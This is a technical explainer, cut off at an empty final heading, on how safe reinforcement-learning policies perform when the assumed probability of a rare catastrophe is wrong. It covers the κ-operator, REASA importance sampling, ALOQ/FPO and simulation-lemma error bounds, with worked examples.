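# How safe policies perform when the assumed probability of a rare catastrophe is wrong

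## What is a rare-event model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A rare-event model is an agent's assumption about how often a rare, damaging event happens, where it happens and what it does. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Trial and error works poorly for catastrophes. A delivery vehicle may cross a mountain pass a thousand times before a rockfall hits it, and the agent then learns of the danger only by losing the vehicle. Designers can instead tell the agent how likely a rockfall is, so that it can learn to travel safely before it encounters one.

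The assumed probability of a rare event may come from a handful of past failures, a simplified theory or a guess, and it is usually somewhat wrong. The agent then acts in a world that differs from the one it prepared for. How much this matters depends on which part of the model is wrong and by how much.

### States, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, a starting distribution and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

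The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given state. Where a task has no natural end, the sum needs a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s and follow π ]

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and an event with probability 0.001 per step has roughly a one in ten chance of occurring within it. With γ = 0.999 the horizon is 1,000 steps, and the chance is over six in ten. An agent with a lower γ can therefore ignore a danger that dominates the plans of an agent with a higher one. Discounting is optional for tasks that end, and *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019)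 sets γ to 1 in all its experiments. The same scheme covers costs, because minimising a cost is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to its negative.

The Q-value of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) | s, a ]

An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy only has to pick the highest one in each state. It can estimate such numbers without knowing the transition probabilities. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every move, in the direction of what the move revealed:

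V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction, and r + γV(s′) is the target. Q-learning, a common version for choosing actions, replaces V(s′) in the target with the highest Q-value at the next state. The κ-operator of Klima and colleagues also changes the target, weighting the worst action at the next state by the assumed probability of the event.

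The ordinary target includes only the next state that occurred. If a disaster happens once in a thousand steps, on average 999 out of a thousand updates pull the estimate towards the value it would have if disasters never happened.

### A mixture of two worlds

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, wrote the environment as a mixture of normal dynamics f and event dynamics g:

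P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p) f(s′ | s, a) + p g(s′ | s)

At each step the event occurs with probability p. If it occurs, g alone determines the agent's next state. Otherwise, f determines it from the current state and action. The action does not appear in g, so once the gust of wind has caught the robot (one of their examples), the direction the robot was about to turn makes no difference. The probability p may vary from state to state but does not depend on the current action either. A policy can still reduce the danger, because its actions determine which states the agent passes through.

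Frank and colleagues require more of a rare event than low probability. The states it leads to must meet three conditions. First, the agent's own actions never lead there under normal dynamics. Second, the event dynamics can lead there from at least one state. Third, for the policy in question, the value computed as if events never happened must differ greatly from the true value in at least one state. They added the third condition because many infrequent events barely change the value estimates.

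Because the last condition refers to a policy, the same accident can be a rare event under one policy and have little effect under another. Frank and colleagues simulated a telecommunications network among ten North American cities. The cheapest layout is a tree of nine links, in which any single failure cuts some cities off from others. Each link fails about once in four years and stays down for about 12 hours. An hour of undelivered traffic costs 200 times what the same traffic earns in a day, so one outage costs more than six years of revenue from the traffic it interrupts. If the network has enough spare links, the same failure only reroutes the data.

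In their smaller test, which used randomly generated environments, ordinary moves gave a reward of about 1, and a rare event with probability 0.001 per step gave about 10,000. The event was a gain rather than a catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to a loss. On average it contributed 10 per step, ten times as much as everything else together. An agent needs about 2,300 steps for a 90 percent chance of seeing the event even once. In the other 10 percent of cases, the agent's 2,300 observations are all accurate, but its estimate misses about ten elevenths of the average reward.

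Later work does not always keep to this definition. Klima and colleagues used grids with a cliff or a puddle that the agent can also step into by itself, which the first condition excludes. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) shifts the emphasis to belief. It requires the event to be high-risk and to have a small real probability, while the agent perceives it as infeasible, so the definition already includes a particular mistake.

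### Rate, place, effect and independence

The assumed probability p is the one the agent trains with, and the true probability q is the one that holds where it acts. Klima and colleagues likewise distinguish the environment's transition probabilities from the expected probability of an event in the agent's internal model. Misspecification is any difference between the training model and the real environment. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats such differences as common in practice, because people approximate the true dynamics with simplified models or estimate them from limited observations. Frank and colleagues assumed that the true rate was known, for instance from the average failure rate of a network. They thought an agent could also learn it from data, but expected this to be difficult in practice.

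The simplest error is in the rate, where p differs from q and everything else is right. Klima and colleagues introduced this error when they tested what they call an incorrect attack model. It is easy to make. Frank and colleagues, whose method takes the true rate as an input, give each of nine network links a failure probability of 1/1460 per day and put the chance that at least one fails on a given day at 0.00896. Nine independent links at 1/1460 would give 0.00615, and 0.00896 is what nine links at 1/1000 would give. Unless the simulator had a feature the paper doesn't mention, the two published numbers disagree by a factor of almost one and a half.

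A model can also have the right average rate but be wrong about where the danger is. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.01 on one stretch of road in ten and zero on the others. An agent that assumes 0.001 everywhere has the correct average, but it understates the danger tenfold on the bad stretch and takes needless precautions on the other nine. Simplifying a model to use one probability for every state can lead to this error. The general model of Klima and colleagues lets the probability depend on the state, but the methods they derive from it use a single constant. Frank and colleagues also used a constant for problems too large to specify state by state.

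The model may also be wrong about what the event does. Suppose an agent at the edge of a cliff, on a grid with four directions of movement, loses control for one move. If an adversary takes over, the agent goes over the edge. If the controls jam in a random direction, it falls one time in four. Klima and colleagues allow for both kinds of disturbance, so the same p can represent risks of falling that differ fourfold at the edge. Severity matters in the same way. In the telecommunications network, where the penalty accrues by the hour, a three-day outage incurs six times the penalty of a 12-hour one.

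The independence assumption is harder to see because the formula doesn't state it. With a fixed p for each state, the mixture model draws events independently at every step, so the probability of an event in a given state is the same whether or not one has just happened. Suppose the network planner closes the tree into a ring of ten links, so that only two failures on the same day can split it. If links fail independently at 1/1460 per day, the ring splits about once in 130 years. If one failure in ten also brings down a neighbouring link, because the cables share a trench, the ring splits about once in four years. Yet a planner who checked each link separately would find its failure rate only a tenth higher.

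Dependence between rare events can also make the world safer than the model predicts. Grand-Clément describes a "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" model, which caps the number of times the dynamics may depart from normal along one trajectory. Once the cap is reached, an agent that still assumes independent draws keeps taking precautions it no longer needs.

Errors in the probability estimates may be correlated even when the events are independent. A planner who derives the danger on two roads from one weather forecast will tend to be wrong about both at once. Robust planning prepares for the worst environment in a set of possible ones. Grand-Clément calls such a set s-rectangular if the transition probabilities out of each state can vary independently of those out of every other state. The set is not s-rectangular if a single forecast parameter governs the danger on both roads.

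### How wrong is "slightly wrong"?

Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and the agent assumes 0.003. The agent overestimates the probability by a factor of three, even though the absolute error is only 0.002.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, defines a distance for each way of speaking. The absolute distance between two models is the largest difference between matching transition probabilities. The ratio distance is the largest ratio between them, with the bigger number on top, minus 1. In the example the two distances are 0.002 and 2. Chatterjee also gives the link between them, for two models that agree on which transitions are possible:

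ratio distance ≤ absolute distance ÷ smallest positive transition probability

Here 0.002 divided by 0.001 is 2, so the example reaches the limit. A given absolute error is a larger relative error when the event is rarer. If the true probability were 0.5, the same error of 0.002 would be a relative error of about 0.4 percent.

For a fixed policy and a single trip, the absolute error multiplied by the loss from the event gives the amount by which the agent misjudges the expected loss. An error of 0.002 comes to 0.2 if the loss is 100, and to 2,000 if it is a million. The relative error gives the factor by which the agent misjudges the event's probability, regardless of the size of the loss. Both figures also need a stated unit of time. A probability of 0.001 per step is nearly 0.02 over a trip of twenty steps, so a designer who confuses the two makes a nearly twentyfold error even if every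 measurement is correct.

If the model rules the event out (p = 0) and the environment does not, the ratio distance is infinite, however small q is. Chatterjee gives an example with two states. In one version the system stays in the first state for ever; in the other it moves to the second with probability ε at each step and never returns. The chance of reaching the second state is 0 in one version and 1 in the other, for every ε above zero. This jump depends on unlimited time. With ε at one in a million and only 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.001, so a deadline or a discount factor removes most of the difference between the versions. Even then, an agent with p = 0 has no reason, under its model, to prepare for the event.

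### Three routes

A small example shows how these distinctions affect choices. A traveller makes the same trip many times and can take any of three routes. The rare event causes a loss of 1,000 each time it happens.

| Route | Cost of the trip | True probability of the event per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | q |
| Middle | 12 | q/10 |
| Long | 14 | 0 |

Each trip ends on arrival, so there is no discounting, and the reward is the negative of the total cost. In the mixture model, each road is a state with its own event probability, and the traveller affects the danger only by choosing which road to be on. A policy is a choice of route. If the policy is always to take the long route, the rockfall is not a rare event by Frank and colleagues' definition, because it does not change that policy's value.

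The traveller does not know the true probability q and plans with an assumed probability p, which may be too high or too low. The traveller may also assume that the middle road has a tenth of the short road's exposure when it has a third, or misjudge the loss from the event, which may turn out to be 5,000. Even if the yearly average is right, the rockfalls may all come in the same wet week and affect trip after trip.

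## How does an agent learn a safe policy against events it has not seen?

Temporal-difference learning adjusts its estimates towards what happened, so an event that never happens in training does not affect them. Designers can account for such an event in two ways. They can include it in the update rule with its assumed probability p and train the agent in a world where it never occurs, as Klima and colleagues did. Or they can train the agent in a simulator where the event happens often and then scale its influence back down, as Frank and colleagues did eleven years earlier.

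### The κ-operator

The κ-operator treats a rare event as a loss of control. At each step one of several controllers chooses the agent's action. The set of controllers, C, contains the agent's own policy π and every alternative the designer wants to prepare for, such as an attacker who picks the worst action available or a fault that picks one at random. Each controller σ is itself a policy, and it holds control in state s with probability p(σ | s). The value of a state averages over what each controller would do there:

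V_κ(s) = Σ_σ p(σ | s) Σ_a σ(a | s) Q(s, a)

The inner sum is the total the agent can expect if σ chooses the action, and the outer sum weights it by the chance that σ is in control. The rest of the learning rule stays as it was, with V_κ in the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γV_κ(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose there is one attacker, who takes over with the same probability p in every state. Q-learning then becomes the algorithm Q(κ):

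V_κ(s) = (1 − p) max_a Q(s, a) + p min_a Q(s, a)

The same formula can be rearranged as the value of the best action minus p times the gap in value between the best and worst actions. A state therefore loses a lot of value if one wrong action is fatal, and almost none if all actions are about equally good.

Expected SARSA(κ) differs in one term. Agents usually take a random action some small fraction ε of the time, so that they keep discovering what other actions do. Q(κ) ignores this and values a state as if the agent always chose its best action when in control. Expected SARSA(κ) averages over what the agent does, random moves included:

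V_κ(s) = (1 − p) Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) + p min_a Q(s, a)

There is also a version for two agents that share one reward and steer a single robot between them, one vertically and the other horizontally. With probability 1 − p nobody interferes, and with probability p/2 each the attacker controls one of them:

V_κ(s) = (1 − p) max_{a₁} max_{a₂} Q + (p/2) min_{a₁} max_{a₂} Q + (p/2) min_{a₂} max_{a₁} Q

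Read in the usual order, the last two terms let the healthy agent choose its move after the attacker does, but a footnote in the paper describes an attacker who moves last. The earlier workshop paper, *Towards learning to best respond when losing control* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018), holds the healthy agent to the move it had planned. For the same p and Q-values, that version gives an equal or lower value.

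### One update by hand

Suppose one move takes the agent to state A, at the edge of a cliff, and another takes it to state B, further inland. Each move has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. State A has three actions, with Q-values 10, 4 and −90. State B has three actions, with Q-values 7, 6 and 5.

Q-learning uses only the value of the best action in each state. Its targets are −1 + 10 = 9 for the move to A and −1 + 7 = 6 for the move to B, so the agent prefers A. With p = 0.1, Q(κ) values A at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0 and B at 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8. The targets become −1 and 5.8, so the agent prefers B. Each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. If the current estimate for the move to A is 9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first update lowers it to 8.

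| Update rule | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 6 |
| Q(κ), p = 0.1 | −1 | 5.8 |
| Expected SARSA, ε = 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Expected SARSA(κ), ε = 0.1, p = 0.1 | −4.2 | 5.7 |

Ordinary Expected SARSA also prefers B here, although it has no model of attacks. Its values account for the chance that its own random moves will take it off the cliff, and these moves affect the values in the same way as a random fault with probability 0.1. An agent that explores therefore has a crude model of rare events, whether or not its designer intended it.

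As p rises, the value of A falls by 100p and the value of B by only 2p. The two are equal when 10 − 100p = 7 − 2p, which gives p = 3/98, or about 0.031. For every larger p, the agent goes to B. An agent that assumes 0.04 and one that assumes 0.4 both do so, although the first values A at 6 and the second at −30. A wrong p changes what the agent does here only if the assumed and true values are on opposite sides of 0.031.

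The threshold depends on who the other controller is. If it is a fault that picks among the three actions at random, the threshold is about 0.087. At p = 0.05, an agent that expects an attacker therefore avoids A, while one that expects a random fault goes there. The calculation also takes the Q-values at A and B as given. In a full problem, these values also depend on p because the agent might lose control in later states, so the designer can find the real threshold only by solving the full problem, or training an agent on it, at several values of p.

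### What the agent still has to experience

The agent needs to know, at least approximately, the set of controllers and their probabilities. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the rewards in advance, because it learns them by acting. It also doesn't need a separate model of the attacker, because the attacker is defined as choosing the action with the lowest Q-value, which the agent can look up in its own table. Klima and colleagues considered the more obvious design of recording in the state who is in control, but this would double the number of states. The design they chose lets the agent learn before any takeover has happened.

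In the cliff grid of Klima and colleagues, the agent gets the −90 in state A by walking off the edge during exploration. It has seen the fall, probably many times, but never the loss of control. Falling is harmless in a simulator, but a real vehicle would need some other source for the number, such as a value the designer enters by hand.

The operator also covers only events that have the same effect as one of the agent's own actions. It covers losing the steering at a cliff edge, because the agent could have steered over the edge itself. It doesn't cover a rockfall, because "get hit by a rock" isn't one of the agent's actions and so has no Q-value to put into the formula. A designer worried about a rockfall therefore can't just set p to its probability and use Q(κ). Frank and colleagues' definition, by contrast, admits only events like the rockfall.

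The 2018 workshop paper sketches a more general model, in which each controller has its own Q-values and therefore its own goals. The agent learns every controller's Q-values from one stream of experience, weighting each observed move by how much more likely the other controller was to make it. An attacker can still take only actions available to the agent, so the model cannot represent the rockfall.

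### Why the values settle

Klima and colleagues prove that if p stays fixed, Q(κ) converges to the robust values that are correct for a world in which the attacker takes over with probability p.

The proof uses a property called non-expansion, which here means that mixing the values of the best and worst actions never pushes two tables of Q-values further apart. If two tables differ by at most 2 in any entry, then in any state their highest values differ by at most 2, and so do their lowest. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted averages therefore differ by at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. The target then multiplies the average by γ. If γ is 0.9, a full round of exact updates brings the tables to within 1.8 of each other, a second round to within 1.62, and so on towards zero. Whatever table the agent starts from, it approaches the same one, which is the only table the update leaves unchanged.

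An agent that learns from experience has only single noisy samples rather than exact averages. To handle these, Klima and colleagues rely on Szepesvári and Littman's theory of generalised MDPs, which allows any non-expansion in place of the usual maximum. The theory requires bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink, but not too fast. In practice the agent must keep trying every action in every state, including the step off the cliff.

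The argument does not require the assumed probability p to be correct. An agent that assumes p = 0.1 when the true probability q is 0.001 converges just as reliably to the robust values for p = 0.1.

The other result concerns a p that shrinks to zero during training. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the κ-operator adds an error of at most γ × p × (the largest gap between best and worst action in any state) to each update. With a gap of 100 and no discounting, this bound is 10 at p = 0.1 and 0.1 at p = 0.001. As p goes to zero, so does the error, and the agent ends with the ordinary optimal values. For Expected SARSA(κ), the random exploration has to fade as well. The result confirms that the new method contains the old one as a limiting case. Shrinking p to zero would be self-defeating as a safety measure, because the agent would go back to preferring state A.

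Expected SARSA(κ) converges when p and exploration are both fixed. The one open case is fixed p with fading exploration, where Klima and colleagues conjecture that it might converge but have no proof.

The proof for fixed p needs a discount factor below 1, but all the paper's experiments use exactly 1. Non-expansion then guarantees only that two value tables don't get further apart. If an agent could circle between two states without penalty, any constant value for those states would satisfy the equations, and learning could settle on any of them. In the paper's grids, every move carries a penalty of 1, and as long as p is below 1 the agent always has some chance of an uninterrupted run to the goal (53 percent for a six-move route at p = 0.1). It can therefore always finish eventually, and the values stay finite. A proof for such tasks would have to use this fact. The published proof doesn't,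 so it doesn't cover the experiments as Klima and colleagues ran them.

### Older and newer relatives of the rule

Chris Gaskett proposed mixing the best and the worst action in 2003, in β-pessimistic Q-learning, where β is the weight on the worst action. Klima and colleagues (2019) compare Q(κ) to this method and present the κ-operator as more general because it allows controllers other than a minimising one. García and Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning lists Gaskett's work, along with Matthias Heger's from 1994, among methods that judge a policy by its worst outcome.

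The main difference is that the p in Q(κ) is a probability, so it can differ from the true value q, while β expresses how pessimistic the designer wants the agent to be, which can be unwise but not false. Klima and colleagues don't keep strictly to this reading, since they also describe the parameter as prescribing how safely the agent should act, and in 2018 they called the control model a robustness target that the designer chooses. A designer who sets p = 0.1 for an event with a best estimate of 0.01 may have made a mistake or added a safety margin, and the update rule is the same in both cases.

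*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mixture but adjusts the weight during training to control how much the agent over- or underestimates the value of its actions, which speeds up learning. The weight does not represent the probability of any event, so the method does not train the agent against a particular attack or failure.

Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q in 1994 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes an opponent that has its own set of actions and plays at every step. In Q(κ), the attacker takes control only with probability p and chooses from the agent's own actions. If p is 1, the agent expects never to be in control again after its present move. This is more pessimistic than assuming a hostile opponent, because the agent could still choose its own moves against an opponent.

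### Making the event common in a simulator

Frank and colleagues' algorithm, REASA (rare-event adaptive stochastic approximation), needs a simulator in which the designer can change how often the event happens. Everything else about the simulator can stay unknown. The event occurs there with probability p_sim, which may be far higher than p, and the algorithm multiplies each target by a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

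w = p / p_sim if the event occurred
w = (1 − p) / (1 − p_sim) if it did not

This is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. Suppose p is 0.001 and the simulator produces the event in half of all steps. Each step with the event then gets a weight of 0.002, and each ordinary step gets a weight of 1.998. On average the event still counts for 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which equals p, but the agent sees it 500 times as often.

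REASA starts with p_sim at one half and adjusts it as it learns. For each state, it keeps one running total of what the event contributes to the state's value and another of what ordinary steps contribute, then sets p_sim to the event's share of their sum. If the event accounts for a third of a state's value by magnitude, it eventually occurs in a third of the simulated steps.

In the test on random environments, Frank and colleagues gave ordinary temporal-difference learning 2,300 real steps for each step they gave REASA. REASA's estimates were still more accurate, and they were nearly as accurate as those of an older algorithm that controls every transition probability in the simulator.

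The larger test used the telecommunications network. REASA settled on a simulated failure probability of 0.155 per day, so each of the nine links failed about every 54 days in simulation instead of every four years. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while ordinary learning reached the same value only in longer runs and after large swings. The faster convergence saved a good deal of computing, because each training episode simulates ten years of traffic, with a new routing problem to solve every day.

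REASA estimates the value of a policy that somebody has already chosen. In the network test, the policy was a simple rule that builds a tree and adds capacity when a link is 90 percent full. A planner could use REASA to estimate how much outages would cost such a network, but REASA couldn't produce a policy that adds a spare link.

The weights also show what a wrong p does. The event's average contribution to the target is its frequency in the simulator, times its weight, times its size:

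p_sim × (p / p_sim) × E[ r + γV(s′) | event ] = p × E[ r + γV(s′) | event ]

The simulated frequency cancels out, so if the assumed probability p is c times the true probability q, the event contributes c times what it should to the estimate. With q at 0.001 and p at 0.003, the weight on ordinary steps falls by only 0.2 percent, but a loss of 1,000 adds 3 per step to the expected loss instead of 1. More simulation makes the estimate steadier but does not correct this error. The κ-operator is affected in the same way. It deducts p times the gap in value between the best and worst actions, so for a given table of Q-values, a threefold error in p triples the deduction.

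The network study may contain such an error, since its two published failure figures differ. If the lower one is correct and the algorithm used the higher one, every simulated outage counted about 1.46 times as much as it should have. If the simulator for ordinary learning ran on the same figure, ordinary learning would not expose the mistake, because both methods would converge to the same wrong value.

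### Choosing a policy as well

Two later methods from Shimon Whiteson's group at Oxford use a simulator to find a policy rather than evaluate one, and neither needs importance weights. Both work with environment variables, conditions that the designer can set in a simulator but not in the field, such as a damaged leg or a misjudged distance.

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2018) introduced ALOQ, which fits a statistical model that predicts the total reward for any combination of policy and conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. ALOQ then alternates between choosing a promising policy and choosing the conditions that would be most informative about that policy's average reward. It applies the assumed probabilities when it computes this average, so it can test a rare condition any number of times without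 giving it more weight.

In one test, a six-legged robot may have damage to any of its four outer legs. Each of these legs has a 10 percent chance of being shortened and a 5 percent chance of being missing, independently of the others. Nearly half of all robots therefore have some damage, so damage is rare only in a relative sense.

ALOQ can also work with probabilities estimated from data. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had unknown friction in its joints, and too much torque would break a joint. The researchers estimated a distribution for the friction from trial runs, then trained one policy on the whole distribution and another on its single most probable value. The first policy's average cost was 31 percent lower, and very high costs occurred in 0.2 percent of its episodes, against 4.2 percent for the second. This is a good reason not to plan around a best guess, but it doesn't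 show what happens if the estimated distribution is wrong, because the test cases came from a finer sample of the same estimate.

ALOQ can't handle policies with many parameters. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with FPO, which trains neural networks by small successive improvements. Before each improvement, FPO chooses how often the rare event should occur in the next batch of training, based on a short summary of how the current policy behaves (the "fingerprint"). It judges the result by the average reward under the assumed probabilities:

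J(π) = Σ_θ p(θ) R(θ, π)

Here θ is a possible condition of the environment, and R is the reward the policy collects under that condition. If the assumed probability of a rare θ is wrong by a factor of c, that condition's term is again wrong by the same factor.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had a 5 percent chance of damage whenever it moved faster than a set speed. Ordinary methods trained at this true rate learned to run too fast because they encountered damage too rarely. FPO raised the rate in training to around 50 percent and learned to stay below the limit. Paul and colleagues then tried fixed training rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent, with no correction. All five learned more slowly at first but ended up with policies about as good as FPO's. Though the researchers didn't describe it this way, these agents trained with an event probability six to fourteen times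 the true one. This probably did little harm for the same reason as in the cliff example, which is that once the assumed probability is high enough to make speeding a bad idea, raising it further doesn't change the best behaviour. The researchers didn't test rates below the true one.

### What is in use now

These methods matter mostly as the starting point for later work. The tables of Q(κ) suit small grids, and research has largely moved from a single assumed probability to more general descriptions of what could go wrong. Robust MDPs, Grand-Clément's subject, replace the single probability with a set of possible environments. Much current work on safe reinforcement learning instead sets a separate limit on the agent's expected harm. Other work keeps the attacker but changes what it can do. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) assumes an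 attacker who falsifies what the agent observes, so the agent still chooses its own action but picks one suited to a state it isn't in.

Risk-sensitive updates are the current methods most similar to the κ-operator. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes the cautious version as a game against nature. Nature may shift the probabilities of the next state in any direction, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the original probabilities. Nature's best move is to multiply the probability of each next state by exp(−bV(s′)), where b sets the degree of caution, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

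The extra weight on a disaster therefore depends on how bad it is, whereas in Q(κ) the weight on the worst action is always p. Suppose a disaster has probability 0.001, the alternative is worth 0, and b is 0.5. The agent treats the disaster as having a probability of about 0.0016 if it is worth −1, and 0.13 if it is worth −10. But a probability of zero stays at zero however large b is. An agent that estimated its probabilities from experience that didn't include the disaster would take no precautions against it under this rule, while in Q(κ) the designer adds the event explicitly.

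## How much can a small error in the assumed probability cost?

An agent that assumes the wrong probability misjudges the value of its policy, but it loses reward only if the error leads it to choose a different policy. A traveller who takes the short road has the same chance of an accident whether they believe that chance is 0.001 or 0.002. The size of the misjudgement is easiest to calculate for a fixed policy.

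### One policy, two probabilities

Suppose rewards depend only on the current state and action. An event then does its damage through the state it leads to, so a crash is a state with a reward of −1,000. Take any policy, and let V_p be its value in the agent's model and V_q its value in the true environment. In both, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

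V_p(s) − V_q(s) = γ { E_p[V_p(s′)] − E_q[V_q(s′)] }

E_p and E_q are averages over the next state in the model and in the true environment. Adding and subtracting E_q[V_p(s′)] gives

V_p(s) − V_q(s) = γ { E_p[V_p(s′)] − E_q[V_p(s′)] } + γ E_q[ V_p(s′) − V_q(s′) ]

The expression in curly brackets now contains only V_p, averaged in two ways. In the mixture model, replacing p with q moves a probability of q − p from the normal dynamics to the event dynamics. The expression therefore equals (q − p)L(s), where L(s) is the value lost per event, meaning the average of V_p after an ordinary step minus its average after an event. The last term is the gap we started with, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives

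V_p(s) − V_q(s) = (q − p) × γ × Σ_x N_q(x) L(x)

N_q(x) is the expected number of visits to state x when events happen with the true probability q, with later visits discounted. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) derives the general version, which holds for any two sets of transition probabilities.

The formula is exact even for large errors. If the error varies from state to state, q(x) − p(x) goes inside the sum. A large error in a state the policy rarely reaches may matter less than a small error at a bridge that every trip crosses.

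A planner who doesn't know q can't compute N_q, but when the error is small, the visits under p are nearly the same. Using them instead gives the slope of the value with respect to the event probability, which the planner can calculate from the model alone. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, develop this idea for problems with a fixed number of steps. They were motivated by transport planning, where planners often leave out unlikely events because they have no data on them. Planners can use the slope to judge whether adding such an event would change the expected cost enough to justify collecting the data, though calculating it still requires an assumption about what the event would do.

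### A failure that never ends

Consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. At each step it may break down, with probability q, and then it earns nothing for ever. Its value is

V_q = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q))

If the model leaves the breakdown out, the agent expects to collect 100.

| True probability q | Actual value | Shortfall from 100 | Limit from the original simulation lemma |
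|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 9.01 | 9.9 |
| 0.002 | 83.47 | 16.53 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 0.02 | 33.56 | 66.44 | 198 |

The exact formula gives the same shortfalls. At q = 0.001, the agent makes 90.99 discounted visits to the working state, and a breakdown reduces the value by 100, so the shortfall is 0.001 × 0.99 × 90.99 × 100 = 9.01. A one-in-a-thousand risk reduces the value by 9 percent because the agent faces this risk at every step and would lose all later earnings in a breakdown.

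The last column comes from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It limits the misjudgement for any policy, given only the size of the model's error. For correct rewards between 0 and 1, it states that

|V_p − V_q| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

Each state has a total error, the sum of the absolute differences between its assumed and true next-state probabilities, and ε is the largest of these totals. In this example ε is 2|q − p|, because moving a probability of |q − p| from one next state to another changes both of their probabilities by that amount. As Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the limit grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). With a longer horizon, the agent has more steps in which to break down and more future reward to lose when it does.

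At q = 0.02 the lemma allows an error of 198, although no policy in this problem can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the proof, which adds a fresh error at every step. If 2 percent of the probability goes to the wrong place each time, the proof has misplaced 200 percent of it after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the share of probability on which the two models still agree. Each step preserves at least 98 percent of it, so at least 36 percent remains after 50 steps and 13 percent after 100. Their limit, again for correct rewards, is

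|V_p − V_q| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the breakdown example, this gives exactly the shortfalls in the table. Lobel and Parr use the same example to prove that no tighter limit holds without further assumptions. No transition error of the same size causes a larger misjudgement than missing a chance of falling permanently into a state that earns nothing.

The error can also be interpreted as a change in the discount factor γ. A breakdown probability of q = 0.001 has the same effect on the value as lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901. The original lemma is therefore a good approximation while q is well below 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here. When q reaches 0.01, the breakdown cuts the value roughly in half, and the lemma overstates the loss by a factor of two.

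Each further increase in q lowers the value by less than the one before. Raising q from 0 to 0.001 lowers the value by 9.01, and raising it to 0.002 lowers it by another 7.52, because an agent that sometimes breaks down already has less future value to lose. Leaving the event out altogether is therefore worse than including it with a probability that is too low by the same absolute amount.

Lobel and Parr give a corresponding limit on the misjudgement for undiscounted tasks that end after H steps. At q = 0.001, the limit is 0.19 for a 20-step task and 4.8 for a 100-step task, so making the task five times as long makes the possible misjudgement about 25 times as large.

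### Where the general limits say little

All these limits scale with the range of possible rewards, which a catastrophe can greatly widen. Suppose the breakdown gives a reward of −1,000 once, after which the agent goes back to work. Rewards now range from −1,000 to 1, so the tight limit for a missed probability of 0.001 is about 9,000. The exact formula gives about 99. The limit is so much higher because it allows for a world in which the agent loses 1,000 at every step forever. If losses have no upper limit, the simulation lemma gives no finite answer. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) handles such problems by weighting states differently when measuring the error.

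Luo and colleagues note that the worst error over all states and actions is also hard to check in practice, and they give a second version of the lemma that averages the error over the available data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This version is weaker for rare events. If the model has a breakdown probability of 0.001 everywhere and the true probability is 0.003, the actual misjudgement is about 14. The original lemma's limit is 19.8, but the averaged version's is about 500, because it takes the square root of a very small number. If the model has p = 0, the divergence and the limit are both infinite.

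Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, show that whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly optimal policy depends on how closeness between models is defined, and they prove both positive and negative results. If only the rate is wrong, and only slightly, the model is close to the true one in the strictest sense they consider, because the probabilities the two models give to any set of next states differ by at most |q − p|.

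### When the policy depends on the probability

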